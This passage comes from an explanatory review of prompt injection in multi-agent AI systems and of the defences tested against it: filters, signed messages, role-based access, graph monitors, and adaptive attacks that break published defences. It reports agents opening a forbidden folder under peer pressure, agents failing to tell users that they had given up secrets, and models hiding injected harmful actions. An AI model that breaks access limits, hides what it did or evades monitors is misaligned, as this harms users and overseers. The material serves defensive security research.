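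*AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a more controlled experiment at the security company Check Point, where its author, Laurmaa, works. One agent had to write a finance report that required a file from a folder it was not allowed to open. To follow the rule, it had to report that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers scripted all ten, so they could vary how many changed their minds while keeping the team the same size.

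The agent opened the forbidden folder in 44% of runs with no reversals and in 98% of runs with eight. In a separate series, open persuasion lowered the violation rate from a baseline of 33% to between 9% and 17%. Teammates argued for opening the folder, claimed that the restriction no longer applied, or asked for a favour in return for earlier help. Perhaps the arguments drew the agent's attention to the rule, while the reversals made breaking it seem normal.

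Check Point's teammate asked for a favour by appealing to help it had already given, and the request failed. In AE Studio's test, the agent still needed help from the forum, which got results by withholding that help until the agent complied. The two tests also used different models and secrets, so they don't establish which kind of request is more dangerous in general.

Check Point's result is the better evidence that numbers matter, but it concerns the share of the team that changed course. Eight reversals out of ten might have a different effect from eight out of 100. The researchers also adjusted the task so that the agent would start out undecided, which made it easier to influence. An agent that almost never breaks the rule when alone may be much harder to influence.

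The agents' own reports would not have revealed the crowd's role. Laurmaa found no mention of a teammate as a reason in more than 400 violations. In AE Studio's test, only eight of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users without prompting, although all 43 admitted it when asked. Of 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered the fact and 109 admitted it. (These totals are larger than 15% and 24% of 181 trials, so they must include other runs.)

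### When additional agents reduce errors

More agents can also catch one another's mistakes. In Jamshidi's comparison, a group of six agents had a hallucination rate of 11.8%, slightly lower than a single agent's 13.1%, even though false claims increased as the six talked. If the conditions were comparable, three agents did better than one and 12 did worse. However, the comparison depends on which model worked alone, because the three models' individual rates ranged from 6.1% to 12.4%.

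Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that chains of agents reduced errors more clearly. They ran 500 chains in which each agent received the original question and all previous answers, then wrote an updated answer. In chains of three, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed some correct material along with the errors.

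The errors may have shrunk because these tests mostly involved ordinary mistakes rather than an attacker's claims. Similarly, in the six-agent groups in *Collective Hallucination*, false claims decreased slightly over the rounds when there was no attack but increased under all three attacks. Reviewers who correct one another's honest mistakes may therefore offer much less protection when an attacker supplies the mistakes on purpose.

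Communication can also make a group more productive. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a test in which Anthropic gave 45 agents their own machines, a shared forum and the goal of finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents specialised, shared tools and reviewed one another's findings. They found many flaws that independently assigned agents missed, though those agents also found flaws that the group didn't. An operator who closed such a forum to stop injections from spreading would lose the benefit of this collaboration.

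### What voting can and cannot prevent

Whether adding agents makes a system more or less secure depends on how many of them must agree before it acts. Suppose five agents each have an independent 10% chance of obeying an injection. If any one of them can send a confidential file alone, the chance of a leak is 41%, compared with 10% for a single agent. If at least three must approve, the chance falls to 0.9%.

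Shared weaknesses limit this protection. Suppose the 10% failure rate includes a 5% chance that an injection fools every copy of the model at once, and the rest comes from independent failures. A majority vote among five copies would then fail about 5.1% of the time, and adding more copies could not bring the rate below 5%.

Mixing models could lower that floor if different injections work on different models. Jamshidi compared six copies of one model with a mixed group in tests where the attacker added false claims.

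| Six agents, no defence | Hallucination rate | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| All GPT-5.3 | 14.8% | 1.22 |
| All Qwen3.8-Max | 10.4% | 1.01 |
| All DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.8% | 0.92 |
| Two of each | 11.8% | 1.08 |

The mixed group did slightly worse than the average of the three uniform groups and clearly worse than six copies of the best model, so diversity itself brought no visible benefit. But these results are averages over many questions. A mixed group might still be less likely to fail all at once, and voting needs diversity to reduce that risk.

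A majority vote can fail even when the models differ if all five agents read the same poisoned document, because asking more of them adds no independent evidence. Voting makes things worse once each agent is more likely than not to comply. In the *LongPIBench* document tests, GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's preferred result 61% of the time. If five copies each had an independent 61% chance of doing so, the majority would give that result about 70% of the time.

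Liu and colleagues found that the agent they tested shifted further when its peers expressed the same position in varied ways than when they gave nearly identical answers, although the average position was mostly the same. Several agents that paraphrase one injected claim might therefore seem to be independent sources to the agent that reads them. To count sources correctly, an orchestrator would need to know where each report's information came from, and the reports may not include this.

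Voting also protects a group only if the attacker can't add voters. In AE Studio's forum, the 24 hostile agents outnumbered the newcomer and would have won any vote open to everyone there. Voting is safer when the operator controls who joins the group, though an injection can still compromise existing members.

### The largest groups tested

The largest group in which researchers have measured how written prompt injections spread appears to be the 30 assistants simulated in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. AE Studio's trials each involved 25 agents, but 24 of them put pressure on a single target. The 256-agent run in *Agent Smith* used an altered picture, and the written instructions its researchers tried did not infect any agents. Anthropic's group of 45 agents and Sumner's group of 64 each worked together on real tasks without an attacker.

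A prediction about written injections among 200 connected agents therefore extrapolates to nearly seven times the size of the largest group measured. Jamshidi's results stop at 12 agents. As the group grew from three to 12 agents in steps of three, the hallucination rate rose by 2.4, 2.1 and then 1.8 percentage points. The shrinking increases might suggest that the rate levels off, but three increases, measured with an unknown connection pattern, are too few to extrapolate to hundreds of agents.

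## Tests of filters, signatures and monitors in agent groups

Developers can also place defences outside the models, in the software that carries text to and between agents. This software can filter text, check signatures on messages, block tool calls that fall outside an agent's role, and monitor for unusual traffic. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, an ICML paper, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested these four defences on one group of agents, separately and together.

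### Fourteen routes into six agents

The group analysed financial filings. An orchestrator divided the work among five specialists, which retrieved documents, ran calculations, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. Paul and Nandy attacked it by 14 routes in four categories:

- direct injection (three routes), through the user's input
- indirect injection (four routes), through retrieved documents, responses from outside services, altered output fields and tool descriptions
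- injection between agents (four routes), such as a poisoned reply, a message formatted to look like a system prompt, or a message so long that it pushes the real system prompt out of the context
- cascading injection (three routes), where the orchestrator sends work to the wrong agent, merges a poisoned result into the final answer, or fails to stop a compromised job.

They prepared 50 attack texts for each route, or 700 in all. Two security researchers wrote the originals, variations came from templates, and the team reworked texts that failed against the agents' system prompts. An attack counted as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

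| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Between agents | Cascading | Average over 14 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

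The last column weights each category by its number of routes. The weighted figure for all four defences together is 3.2%, but Paul and Nandy report 4.2%. They may have averaged only the results for direct and indirect injection, because 4.2% is exactly halfway between the two and they describe the remaining successes as direct and indirect attacks. If 4.2% is a mistake, it makes the defences look slightly worse than they were.

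Other figures are harder to explain. With 200 attack texts in a category, running each text once can only give success rates in steps of half a point, so 2.8% and 1.2% must come from repeated runs or from a calculation that the paper doesn't describe. The combined result for direct injection, 3.8%, is also surprisingly good. Filters alone cut the original 19% success rate by 10.6 points, monitoring alone cut it by five, and the other two defences didn't reduce it. To reach 3.8% together, filters and monitoring would have to stop almost entirely different attacks.

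The choice of models also limits the results. Paul and Nandy ran every route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, and reported the highest rate, so the 31.2% reflects the weakest model on each route. Newer models may start from a much lower rate. In the web relay of *Kill-Chain Canaries*, for example, the two Claude models removed every injection.

Paul and Nandy adjusted their attacks to get past the system prompts, then kept the attacks fixed while testing the defences. The fall from 31.2% therefore shows how well the defences stop attacks designed for a group without them. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better.

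### Filters at each boundary

Developers can place a filter at an agent's input, at its output, or on the channel between two agents. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues for controls on the connections between components, because a defence inside one agent can no longer track data once the agent passes it on.

Paul and Nandy describe filters at every agent boundary. Each filter checks that a message has the expected structure, runs a small classifier that looks for instructions in what should be data, and enforces a maximum length. Indirect injection fell from 43% to 9.5%.

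Yet injection between agents stayed at 31%, which doesn't fit that description. If every message between agents passed through a filter, the classifier should have caught at least some of the instructions in them. The length limit was meant to stop overlong messages, and stopping those alone would have lowered the average to 24%. Perhaps the filters in this test covered only text from users and tools. Whatever the reason, the result is no evidence that filtering messages between agents works.

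The design builds on *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), which placed two filters between a single agent and its tools. Both filters are language models that are given the user's task. The Minimizer removes from the agent's request any private data the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer rewrites the tool's response to leave out any suspected injection. The table gives the filters' results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks.

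| Filter | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 83% | 50% |
| Minimizer | 18% | 70% | 50% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74% | 69% |
| Both | 0% | 58% | 59% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack but lowered performance on ordinary work by about nine points. Adding the Minimizer did not improve security in this test and lowered performance by another 16 points, because it sometimes removed information that the task needed. An operator who stacks filters may therefore lose a lot of useful work for little added security.

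Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on four benchmarks, but their results show a 16% attack success rate on one of them, Agent Security Bench. They blame the benchmark, which gave agents the attacker's tools whether or not the agents had chosen them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When they let undefended agents choose their own tools, attack success fell from 74% to 9%, so most of the apparent vulnerability came from the test's design.

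They also suspected that the standard attacks were too easy, so they built a harder series for AgentDojo's chat tasks. The Sanitizer again stopped all the standard attacks, but attacks disguised as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model that knew about the defence and had ten rounds to improve its attacks succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. The total for PromptArmor, a rival defence that detects injections and cuts them out, was 75.5%.

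Filters that match known patterns need a new rule for each variant of an attack (*Authenticated Workflows*, 2026). The Sanitizer partly avoids this by rewriting the whole response, but it needs an extra model call for every tool result. On AgentDojo, it raised output tokens to 2.67 times the undefended level, while input tokens fell by about half.

### Signed messages

A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. It lets the receiver check that the message came from the key's holder and that nobody has changed it since. Paul and Nandy add a provenance record that lists the agent that wrote the message, the task it was doing, and every earlier contributor. Receivers set aside messages without a valid signature.

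Injection between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy say this is because injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But an injection that has hijacked an agent doesn't need to forge one, because the agent's own software will sign whatever the agent writes. In the earlier supplier example, the web subagent's report would have a valid signature even though it contained the false requirement to attach the contract.

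The meaning of the 91% figure therefore depends on how the attack messages entered the group. If the testers forged messages in an agent's name, the signature check would reject them, and the result would show that signatures stop impersonation. If the testers hijacked an agent and had it write the messages, the check should have accepted them. The provenance record could help in that case, for example if receivers distrusted anything derived from a web page. But the paper describes no such rule, and a strict version would also block honest reports about web pages.

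The reported success rates are another reason for the same doubt. Paul and Nandy say that signing blocks three of the four routes between agents. The fourth, in which an agent sends an overlong message, succeeded 28% of the time without signing, and signing does not shorten a message. If the other three rates fell to zero and this one stayed the same, the average would be 7%. For the average to reach 2.8%, the rate for overlong messages must have dropped to 11.2% or less, and the paper does not explain why it would.

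*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes AttestMCP, which signs the requests that an agent sends to its tools. The signature shows only where a request came from and that it arrived unchanged. A separate table lists the tools the agent may use and the arguments it may give them. The software fills in this table before the agent reads any untrusted content, and the agent cannot extend it. The table is the main defence because it works the same way whatever the agent has read.

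Signing itself scales well. It added three milliseconds per message in Paul and Nandy's test, so the total added time grows in proportion to traffic. Their method needs one key pair per agent, or 200 key pairs for 200 agents. AttestMCP uses signatures that require the sender and receiver to share a secret. If every pair of agents in a fully connected group of 200 needed its own secret, the operator would have to manage 19,900 secrets.

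### Access limited by role

The third defence, least privilege, gives each agent only the tools it needs. In Paul and Nandy's agent group, the retrieval agent could query documents but not run code, and the code agent could run calculations but not open the compliance databases. A gateway outside the models enforced these limits.

They report that this eliminated privilege escalation, meaning no agent used a tool outside its role. That is believable, since the gateway blocks such calls even from a fully hijacked agent. However, attack success over all 14 routes fell only from 31.2% to 26.1%, and injection between agents didn't fall at all. Many harmful actions use only the tools an agent is supposed to have. For example, a hijacked compliance agent could misuse its own authority to approve a bad request, and the gateway wouldn't block it.

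The limits add no delay while the agents work, because the operator sets them in advance, but setting them correctly takes effort. With 200 agents and 20 tools, the operator has 4,000 permissions to decide, or 200 if the agents share ten roles. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) warns that fine-grained limits add a lot of coordination work and can break a long task if an agent lacks access it turns out to need.

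### Monitoring who talks to whom

Paul and Nandy's communication monitor represents the group as a graph, with agents as points and messages as arrows between them. It flags messages between agents that shouldn't be writing to each other, unusual message volumes, odd content and steps in the wrong order. It reduced cascading attacks from 28% to 4.5%, which matches their statement that it caught 84% of them. It reduced indirect injection only from 43% to 38%, and injection between agents only from 31% to 24%. In both of these, a hostile instruction can travel along a normal route.

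The monitor runs alongside the agents without delaying their messages, so a message may reach its recipient before the monitor has checked it. Paul and Nandy say that the monitor caught attacks before they spread, but they report no detection times or false alarm rate.

The monitor is based on a design in *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which includes tools as well as agents in the graph. Before the system starts, a language model lists the expected sequences of steps and the likely attack sequences, and human experts correct the list. While the agents work, one model checks each agent's behaviour and another checks the messages for injections. If a sequence matches a known attack, the monitor checks it again with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person.

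One of their two case studies shows why the graph alone is not enough. A three-agent email assistant sorted incoming mail, summarised important messages and answered routine ones automatically. An attacker sent it a fake notice from the personnel department that asked the recipient to forward the message. The assistant forwarded it, along with a link to a malicious website. The email took the same path through the agents as a routine message that deserves a reply, so only a check of its content could reveal the attack.

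The other case study used Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose system, which has an orchestrator and three other agents. A text file contained a claim that it could be read only by running it as a program. When run, it uploaded a private file to an outside server. The monitor recognised this attack and both attacks on the email assistant. But He and colleagues give no detection rate or false alarm rate, so the case studies show only that such a monitor can work. They also say that an attacker might mislead the monitor, since it relies on language models, and that keeping and analysing the graph could take substantial resources in large systems.

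Paul and Nandy likewise expect that a group of hundreds of agents may need an approximate version of the graph, since the number of possible message sequences grows rapidly with the number of agents. If all agents can write to each other, there are 3,750 possible sequences of four messages among six agents and about 314 billion among 200. A monitor only has to examine the sequences that occur, but no expert could review a list of the acceptable ones unless the operator restricts which agents may write to which others.

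Two other designs save effort by concentrating their checks on part of the group. *PropGuard* (2026) examines small suspicious parts of the graph instead of the whole, and reports stable results as agents and rounds of conversation increase. M-Guard, one of the defences reproduced in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026), checks agents more often if they have an important role or a central position. This fits the earlier finding that hubs can spread an injection furthest, but it gives an attacker a reason to start with an agent at the edge.

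### From eight agents to eighty

Some monitors learn from examples to detect attacks in the graph. They use a graph neural network, which assesses each agent using its own messages and those of its neighbours. Because the network applies the same calculation to every agent, it can run on a larger group than the one it was trained on.

*G-Safeguard* (2025) tests this. Its developers trained the monitor on groups of eight agents, then applied it to groups of up to 80 without further training. When the monitor flags an agent, it cuts that agent's outgoing links. By the fourth round of conversation, attack success was as follows:

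| Agents | No defence | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

The monitor kept most of its effect in groups ten times the size of those it was trained on. Without a defence, attack success didn't rise with the number of agents, but it rose with every round of conversation, from almost zero in the first. Early detection is important because of this rise across rounds. With the monitor, attack success stayed at or below 3.5% in every round at these group sizes.

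Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested groups of up to 80 agents in *SAIGuard*. Their monitor estimates how a message would affect the whole group before delivering it. It learns only from normal traffic and flags a message if the predicted state of any agent, or of the group, looks too unusual. It then blocks the message or asks the sender to rewrite it, so the group keeps all its members. With eight agents running GPT-4o-mini, average attack success over four types of attack fell from 34.6% to 5.4% with SAIGuard, and to 17.4% with G-Safeguard. Most of SAIGuard's advantage came from attacks that poison memory or misuse tools. Against prompt injection, the two were nearly equal, at 8.5% and 9.4%.

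Shi and colleagues report that, with 20, 50 and 80 agents, their monitor also had the lowest attack success of the methods they compared. They don't say whether they retrained it for each size, and they don't report false alarms at those sizes. False alarms could increase with more agents because the monitor compares every agent's state with a threshold of about three standard deviations. If the states were independent and normally distributed, a clean message would cross at least one threshold about 1% of the time with eight agents, 10% with 80 and 24% with 200. Real states are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but an operator should measure false alarms again after adding agents.

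These groups are larger than the 30 assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but some of their agents were hostile from the start. The researchers tested how far those agents could mislead or misdirect the others, and did not follow a single injection as it copied itself through the group.

A change of task can weaken a monitor more than a change in group size. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained G-Safeguard on its usual artificial attacks, then tested it on records of four-agent groups working on unfamiliar tasks. It gave an unsafe record a higher risk score than a safe one 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After training on records of the new tasks, it reached 70%.

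Companies may not want to share such records, which can contain private prompts and documents. Yu and colleagues therefore let each company train a monitor on its own records and share only the resulting adjustments. Their monitor reached 73% on the same tasks and cut successful attacks by 43% in live tests on AgentDojo, so it is still far from reliable. The training labels came from an automated judge, and a separate check by GPT-5 agreed with them only moderately.

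Their monitor also scores the agents that sent text to the one about to act, and uses the highest risk score in the whole group. This can catch an injection that began upstream. But an agent with 20 sources has 21 chances of a high score, so the operator must raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, and the monitor will then miss more attacks. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, found that the signals separating hostile from normal messages fade over successive rounds, and fade faster when agents have more links.

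### The cost of checking every message

In the group of agents that Paul and Nandy tested, a typical job involved 15 messages between agents. Signing took three milliseconds per message and filtering took 12, which added 225 milliseconds to a job of 4.8 seconds, or 4.7%. The filter's classifier also flagged 2.3% of harmless text. If its errors are independent and it checks each message once, about 29% of clean jobs would contain at least one false alarm.

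In one incident in 2026, agents exchanged about 70,000 messages. At the same rates, the filter would raise about 1,610 false alarms on that many harmless messages. Signing and filtering them would take about 17.5 minutes of processing in total, at 15 milliseconds each. This is a rough extrapolation that assumes the rates measured on six agents and financial documents would hold for larger groups and other traffic, which nobody has tested.

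The processing time would be manageable, because many machines can check messages in parallel and each check delays a message by only 15 milliseconds. A filter that called a full language model, at one second per call, would need more than 19 hours of processing for the same traffic.

The false alarms are harder to deal with. A person who spent three minutes on each would need about 80 hours to review all 1,610. Their number also depends on how the operator connects the agents. With one message per link, a group of 200 agents would produce about nine false alarms if all messages went through one orchestrator, and about 915 if every agent wrote to every other agent.

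An operator could automatically discard flagged messages without review, but other agents may be waiting for them. Yu and colleagues let the agent rewrite a flagged answer once and then check the new version. This can save useful work, but each flag requires another model call. They set their threshold to allow false alarms on up to 10% of clean jobs. That is more than four times the rate of Paul and Nandy's classifier, although that classifier judges single messages and a job contains many.

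## What determined attackers achieve

Many of the defence tests described so far used a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. MINE, for example, stopped far fewer attacks on long passages once its developers used their knowledge of how it works to attack it.

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks makes it look stronger than it is, for two reasons. Its developers often know the listed attacks, or similar ones, and adjust the defence until it stops them. The listed attacks also tend to be ones that worked on older models, so a newer model may resist them all and still follow a newly worded injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. The benchmark's standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, but a program that could revise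 its injections after each failure succeeded on 75% of the tasks.

### How an adaptive test works

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes some injections, scores how close each came to working, and uses the most promising ones to write the next batch. Either a person or a language model can run the loop. Testers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once its design leaks.

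Nasr and colleagues point out that the search loop becomes little better than random guessing if the attacker learns only whether an injection worked. Their program therefore read the agent's replies, and a second language model graded each attempt from 1 to 10. When the defence was a detector, the program also received the detector's confidence score.

An adaptive test can only show that a defence fails. If a program hasn't broken the defence after 800 attempts, a better program or a more patient person still might.

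### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

The table covers the defences placed around two commercial models in AgentDojo. The first figure in each pair is for the benchmark's standard injection, and the second is for the search program, which had up to 800 attempts on each of 80 tasks.

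| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks off the untrusted text) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
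| PIGuard detector | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the ordinary work the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompt wording add no robustness. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, where attacks succeeded 47% of the time with it and 75% without it. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, so part of that difference may be due to chance.

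The search program also defeated the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, succeeding 96% of the time, compared with 5% for the standard injection. *LongPIBench* had tested only the smallest version of Meta SecAlign.

The attacks were cheap. Across all the combinations of model and defence, the median successful search needed between 13 and 110 attempts.

Keeping MELON's design secret gave it only limited protection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers' search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design and 95% of the time with it. This partly answers the fair objection that real attackers rarely see a detector's confidence score.

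More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and as a group they did better than the program. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attempted, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because a success by any participant counted. Three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored lower than the program.

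Most individual submissions still failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. An attacker facing MELON would therefore need far more attempts on average, but participants still succeeded. Submissions succeeded more often with some other defences than without them. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the rate rose from 12.8% to 32.5% with the Protect AI detector. These rates are a poor measure of a defence's strength because prizes went to the shortest working injections, which led participants to keep resubmitting attacks that already worked.

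### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, run by the security company Gray Swan with support from AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier public contest that Gray Swan held on attacking agents.

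Each scenario gave the attacker one place to put text, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to show no sign of that action, so the success rates for those scenarios leave out attacks that worked but that the user could have noticed.

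Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant, at 8.5%. These rates would be much higher without the concealment rule, which counts an attempt as successful only if the model also conceals the attack. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed the attack in roughly half of those. Opus concealed the attack in only 24% of the cases where it took the action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts.

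Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, even though a low proportion of attempts against it succeeded. They broke Gemini in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

The rules helped the attackers in some ways. Attackers could see the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan also had vendors switch off any separate filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn. That limit applies only to attackers of similar skill and persistence, and skill varied widely, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the successes.

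### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The success rate depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Sonnet.

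Someone who develops an attack on a strong model can expect it to work on many weaker ones. In a system that mixes models, a cheap subagent therefore gets little protection from running on a different model from the orchestrator if the attacker developed the attack on a model more resistant than both.

Some attacks also carried over between tasks. One family of 63 nearly identical injections worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with such a template doesn't need to know exactly what each agent in a group is doing.

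Automated attacks show the same barrier between weak and strong models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted two jailbreaking programs to 80 pairs of user task and attacker task in AgentDojo. The first needs full access to the model's internals to choose the injected text token by token. The second only sends text to the agent, reads the response and has a language model improve the wording. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the first succeeded 24.1% of the time and the second 45.2%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the difference to the first program's instability when computing time is limited.

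Injections optimised on small open models didn't work on GPT-5. When the simpler program attacked GPT-5 directly, about 5% of attempts succeeded, and the reported success rate within four attempts was 30%. The two figures can't describe the same set of attempts, because four attempts with an average success rate of 5% would produce a success at most 20% of the time. Either way, GPT-5 was much harder to attack than the small models, but repeated attempts still raised the chance of success.

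The model used to write injections can also limit an attacker. More capable models wrote better injections, but some models with safety training refused to write them. Extra effort may also bring diminishing returns. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, attack success rose only from 26.0% after two rounds of revision to 30.8% after 12. When the attacking model received feedback that a filter was blocking its injections, it produced wordings that passed the filter but had less influence on the agent. A filter may therefore reduce the damage even if an attacker can get past it.

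### What developers report about newer models

Developers have begun to publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. The most useful cards give attack success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared four large developers in the spring of 2026 and found that only Anthropic published these figures.

Its figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show why a single number isn't enough. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. The formula for repeated exposure, which assumes that attempts are independent, gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. It works fairly well for ten but badly overstates the risk for 100, probably because almost every attack fails in some scenarios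 while attacks succeed quickly in others.

The agent's working environment also mattered. VentureBeat reports that for the next version, Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

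Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. According to TechFeed, it replaced the earlier one after Claude models had nearly stopped failing it. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the attack success rate was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For the best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, it was 16.5% within 15 attempts.

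Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a very good result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about 2%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a similar improvement. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

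GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in Anthropic's, which used a different selection of attacks. These results therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

Like any fixed list of attacks, both Astra tests probably understate what an attacker who works on Astra itself could achieve. The Gray Swan attacks came from contests held in the first four months of 2026, before anyone outside OpenAI could have adapted an attack to Astra, and attacks that beat weaker models seldom beat stronger ones. In the internal test, OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red, whose attacks it had also trained Astra against. Results from continuing contests and bug bounties would be a better guide. Gray Swan has continued to hold contests, most recently in August, and has started a three-week bug bounty on agents in commercial use, according to the *Beam Model Technical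 Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection.

### When many agents give an attacker many attempts

The attacks in all these tests targeted one agent at a time, and none of the tests was designed to measure the effect of context length. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo's short office tasks, as did Hofer and colleagues. Dziemian and colleagues put the injection in the last part of a prepared conversation and gave the agent one turn to respond.

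OpenAI's card includes one test that simulates a group of agents. An agent with a browsing task could find a message board where other agents had apparently left instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI notes that its measurements don't cover agents that work for the same user in the same software, as an orchestrator and its subagents usually do.

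If 200 agents visit an attacker's website, the number of separate attempts the attacker gets depends on what each agent reads. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model in the same scenario, at least half worked a second time on the Claude and GPT models. On average, attempts on Opus 4.5 worked 0.5% of the time. One simple explanation that fits both figures is that about one injection in 100 works on half of all readings and the rest never work. The table applies this explanation to 200 agents that all run Opus 4.5.

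| What the agents read | Chance that at least one is hijacked | Average number hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| A different untested injection each | 63% | 1 |
| The same untested injection | 1% | 1 |
| The same injection, after it has worked in a test | Practically 100% | 100 |

An attacker who posts one untested text gets roughly one attempt, however many agents read it. To get 200 attempts, the attacker must vary the text, for instance by having the website send each visitor a different version. The case in the last row is the worst for the operator. To reach it by testing injections privately on the same model, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.5%. The estimate of 100 hijacked agents is probably too high for a group with varied tasks, because the repeat runs used identical scenarios.

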